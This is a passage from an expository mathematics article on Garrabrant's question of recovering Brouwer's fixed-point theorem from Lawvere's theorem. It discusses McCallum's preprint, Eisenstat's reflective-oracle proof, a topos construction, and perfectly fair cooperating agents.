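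A different argument shows that X can't be a countable union of manifolds, such as curves and surfaces. It considers only how policies respond to one convergent sequence of agents and its limit. Such an X is a union of countably many compact pieces, and each piece gives a compact set of these responses. No compact set contains all the responses close to a given one, so by Baire's category theorem, countably many compact sets can't cover the space of responses.

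Simmons also asked how many bits an agent would need if only policies of limited precision were included. Suppose agents are bit strings, and each policy reads the first n bits of the opponent and returns 0 or 1. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such policies, so an agent needs at least 2ⁿ bits to specify its own. For n = 10, an agent needs at least 1,024 bits, but its opponents read only the first 10.

Each of Scott's spaces maps continuously onto the space of continuous functions from itself to itself. A commenter on Garrabrant's post showed that a space with this property would solve the problem if it also contained a copy of [0, 1] and had a continuous map onto that copy that left the copy's points fixed. Scott's spaces have no such map, because every continuous function from a Scott space to the ordinary interval is constant. The function's value at ⊥ has to approximate all its other values, and no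 real number approximates a different one in the required sense.

### Two topologies on one set

In 2020 Rupert McCallum thought he had found a suitable X, the set of bit strings whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. After Alex Mennen pointed out a problem, McCallum changed the construction to use two topologies on this set. In the finer one, A′, strings are close if they agree on a long countable initial stretch. In the coarser one, A″, they are close if they agree at a large finite set of chosen positions. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims that there is a continuous surjection from A′ onto the continuous functions from A″ to a ball of any dimension. The surjection must also meet a condition that Higuchi calls descent, which makes f(y, y) continuous in the coarser topology. Lawvere's proof requires this continuity because otherwise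 the diagonal policy might not be in the table.

The argument about bit strings rules this out, even for [0, 1]. In the coarser topology, finitely many bits are again enough to estimate f(y, y) to within 1/6, so the contrary policy is continuous and belongs to no agent. McCallum's proof instead concerns whether the agents whose policy takes some value in a given open set form an open set, but that property doesn't make f(y, y) continuous.

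The preprint also claims that the standard axioms of set theory imply a negative answer to Garrabrant's question. Lawvere's proof is constructive and Brouwer's is not, so McCallum argues that the surjection would have to contain all the missing information. To get a contradiction, he uses a model of a weak theory of computable mathematics in which, he claims, some continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has no fixed point. This can happen on a square, as Baigger's map shows, but the weak theory proves that a fixed point exists on an interval, so the proof doesn't work as written.

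The preprint received little attention. McCallum announced it in a May 2020 forum post, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. Mennen replied with a correction to a side claim about computational complexity, which McCallum accepted. The October 2026 edition of Higuchi's survey describes the preprint's claims without reproducing the proofs.

Garrabrant's question still appears to be open. AI solved many well-known problems in 2026, including whether non-sofic groups exist, a central question in group theory that appears in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But no person or AI seems to have published a solution to Garrabrant's question.

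### Replacing continuity with computability

Eisenstat answered a version of the question in which computability with a reflective oracle O takes the place of continuity.

| Garrabrant's question | Eisenstat's version |
|---|---|
| A point of X | The number of a machine that can call O |
| A continuous policy | A function from numbers to probabilities that some always-halting machine with O implements |
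| A continuous map from agents to policies | One machine that reproduces any agent's response to any opponent |
| Every continuous policy belongs to an agent | Every policy computable with O belongs to a machine |

The table of machines described earlier meets all these requirements. In Eisenstat's proof of Brouwer's theorem for a continuous function h, the oracle also needs a record of which small boxes h maps into which intervals. Lawvere's argument then gives a machine whose output probabilities are a fixed point of h.

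This proof is circular because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem. The oracle has to answer questions about the diagonal machine correctly, so its answers already contain a fixed point of h, and Lawvere's argument only locates it. A topological solution would avoid the circularity only if someone could construct X without using Brouwer's theorem.

Eisenstat finds the computable version equally satisfying for studying reflective agents. He expected that one could state it in a category where Lawvere's theorem applies directly. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a setting of this kind for a different purpose. The setting is a *topos*, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which the law of excluded middle fails. In this topos, the natural numbers map onto the set of all infinite lists of numbers in [0, 1], so Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's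 in a few lines. They do not map onto the set of infinite lists of points on a circle, because a circle can be rotated without fixing any point.

The construction uses a sequence μ, discovered by Joseph Miller, whose entries are numbers in [0, 1]. If program n computes a number in [0, 1] from μ, and gets the same number however the entries of μ are written as digits, then that number is μ(n). For example, if program n computes 1 − μ(n), then μ(n) = 1 − μ(n), so μ(n) is 1/2. Cantor's method of finding a number missing from a list doesn't work here, because it must repeatedly decide which side of an entry to move to, and in close cases the decision depends on how the entry is written.

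Miller used a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to prove that μ exists, so this route to Brouwer's theorem is circular too. It also doesn't settle the topological question. Bauer and Hanson show that no function from the reals to the reals in their topos has a jump, but they don't know whether all such functions are continuous.

### A perfectly fair agent

Garrabrant also posed a stronger version of the problem, which would allow an agent that treats every opponent exactly as the opponent treats it. Let action 1 be cooperation. If every continuous policy belongs to an agent, then for any agent A there is an agent A′ that cooperates with each B as often as B cooperates with A. For A′ to match how opponents treat A′ itself, we need A′ = A, which surjectivity doesn't guarantee.

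The stronger version asks for a map from agents to policies that is *ubiquitous*. This means that for every continuous rule assigning a policy to each agent, some agent already has the policy that the rule assigns to it. A ubiquitous map is surjective, because the rule may assign the same policy to everyone. The rule "assign to A the policy of cooperating with each B as often as B cooperates with A" then gives an agent A with

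f(A, B) = f(B, A) for every B.

Unlike FairBot, this agent cooperates with exactly the same probability as its opponent. A similar rule gives an unfair agent, which cooperates with probability 1 − p when its opponent cooperates with probability p. When these two agents play each other, each cooperates with probability 1/2.

Ubiquity relates to surjectivity as the recursion theorem relates to a universal interpreter. Eisenstat uses the recursion theorem to prove the stronger version for reflective oracles. In that setting, the fair agent is the one from the previous section that uses O to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. When it plays against a copy of itself, the result depends on O.

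In a topological solution, f would settle the outcome in advance, but the outcome could still jump when an agent's rule changed slightly. As in the shifted "copy" example, let Aₜ be an agent whose probability of cooperating is its opponent's probability plus t. Its match with A jumps from mutual defection to mutual cooperation as t passes 0. If Aₜ approached A from both sides as t tended to 0, continuity would require f(A, A) to be both 1 and 0. So a tiny change to the fair rule must sometimes lead to an agent far from A.
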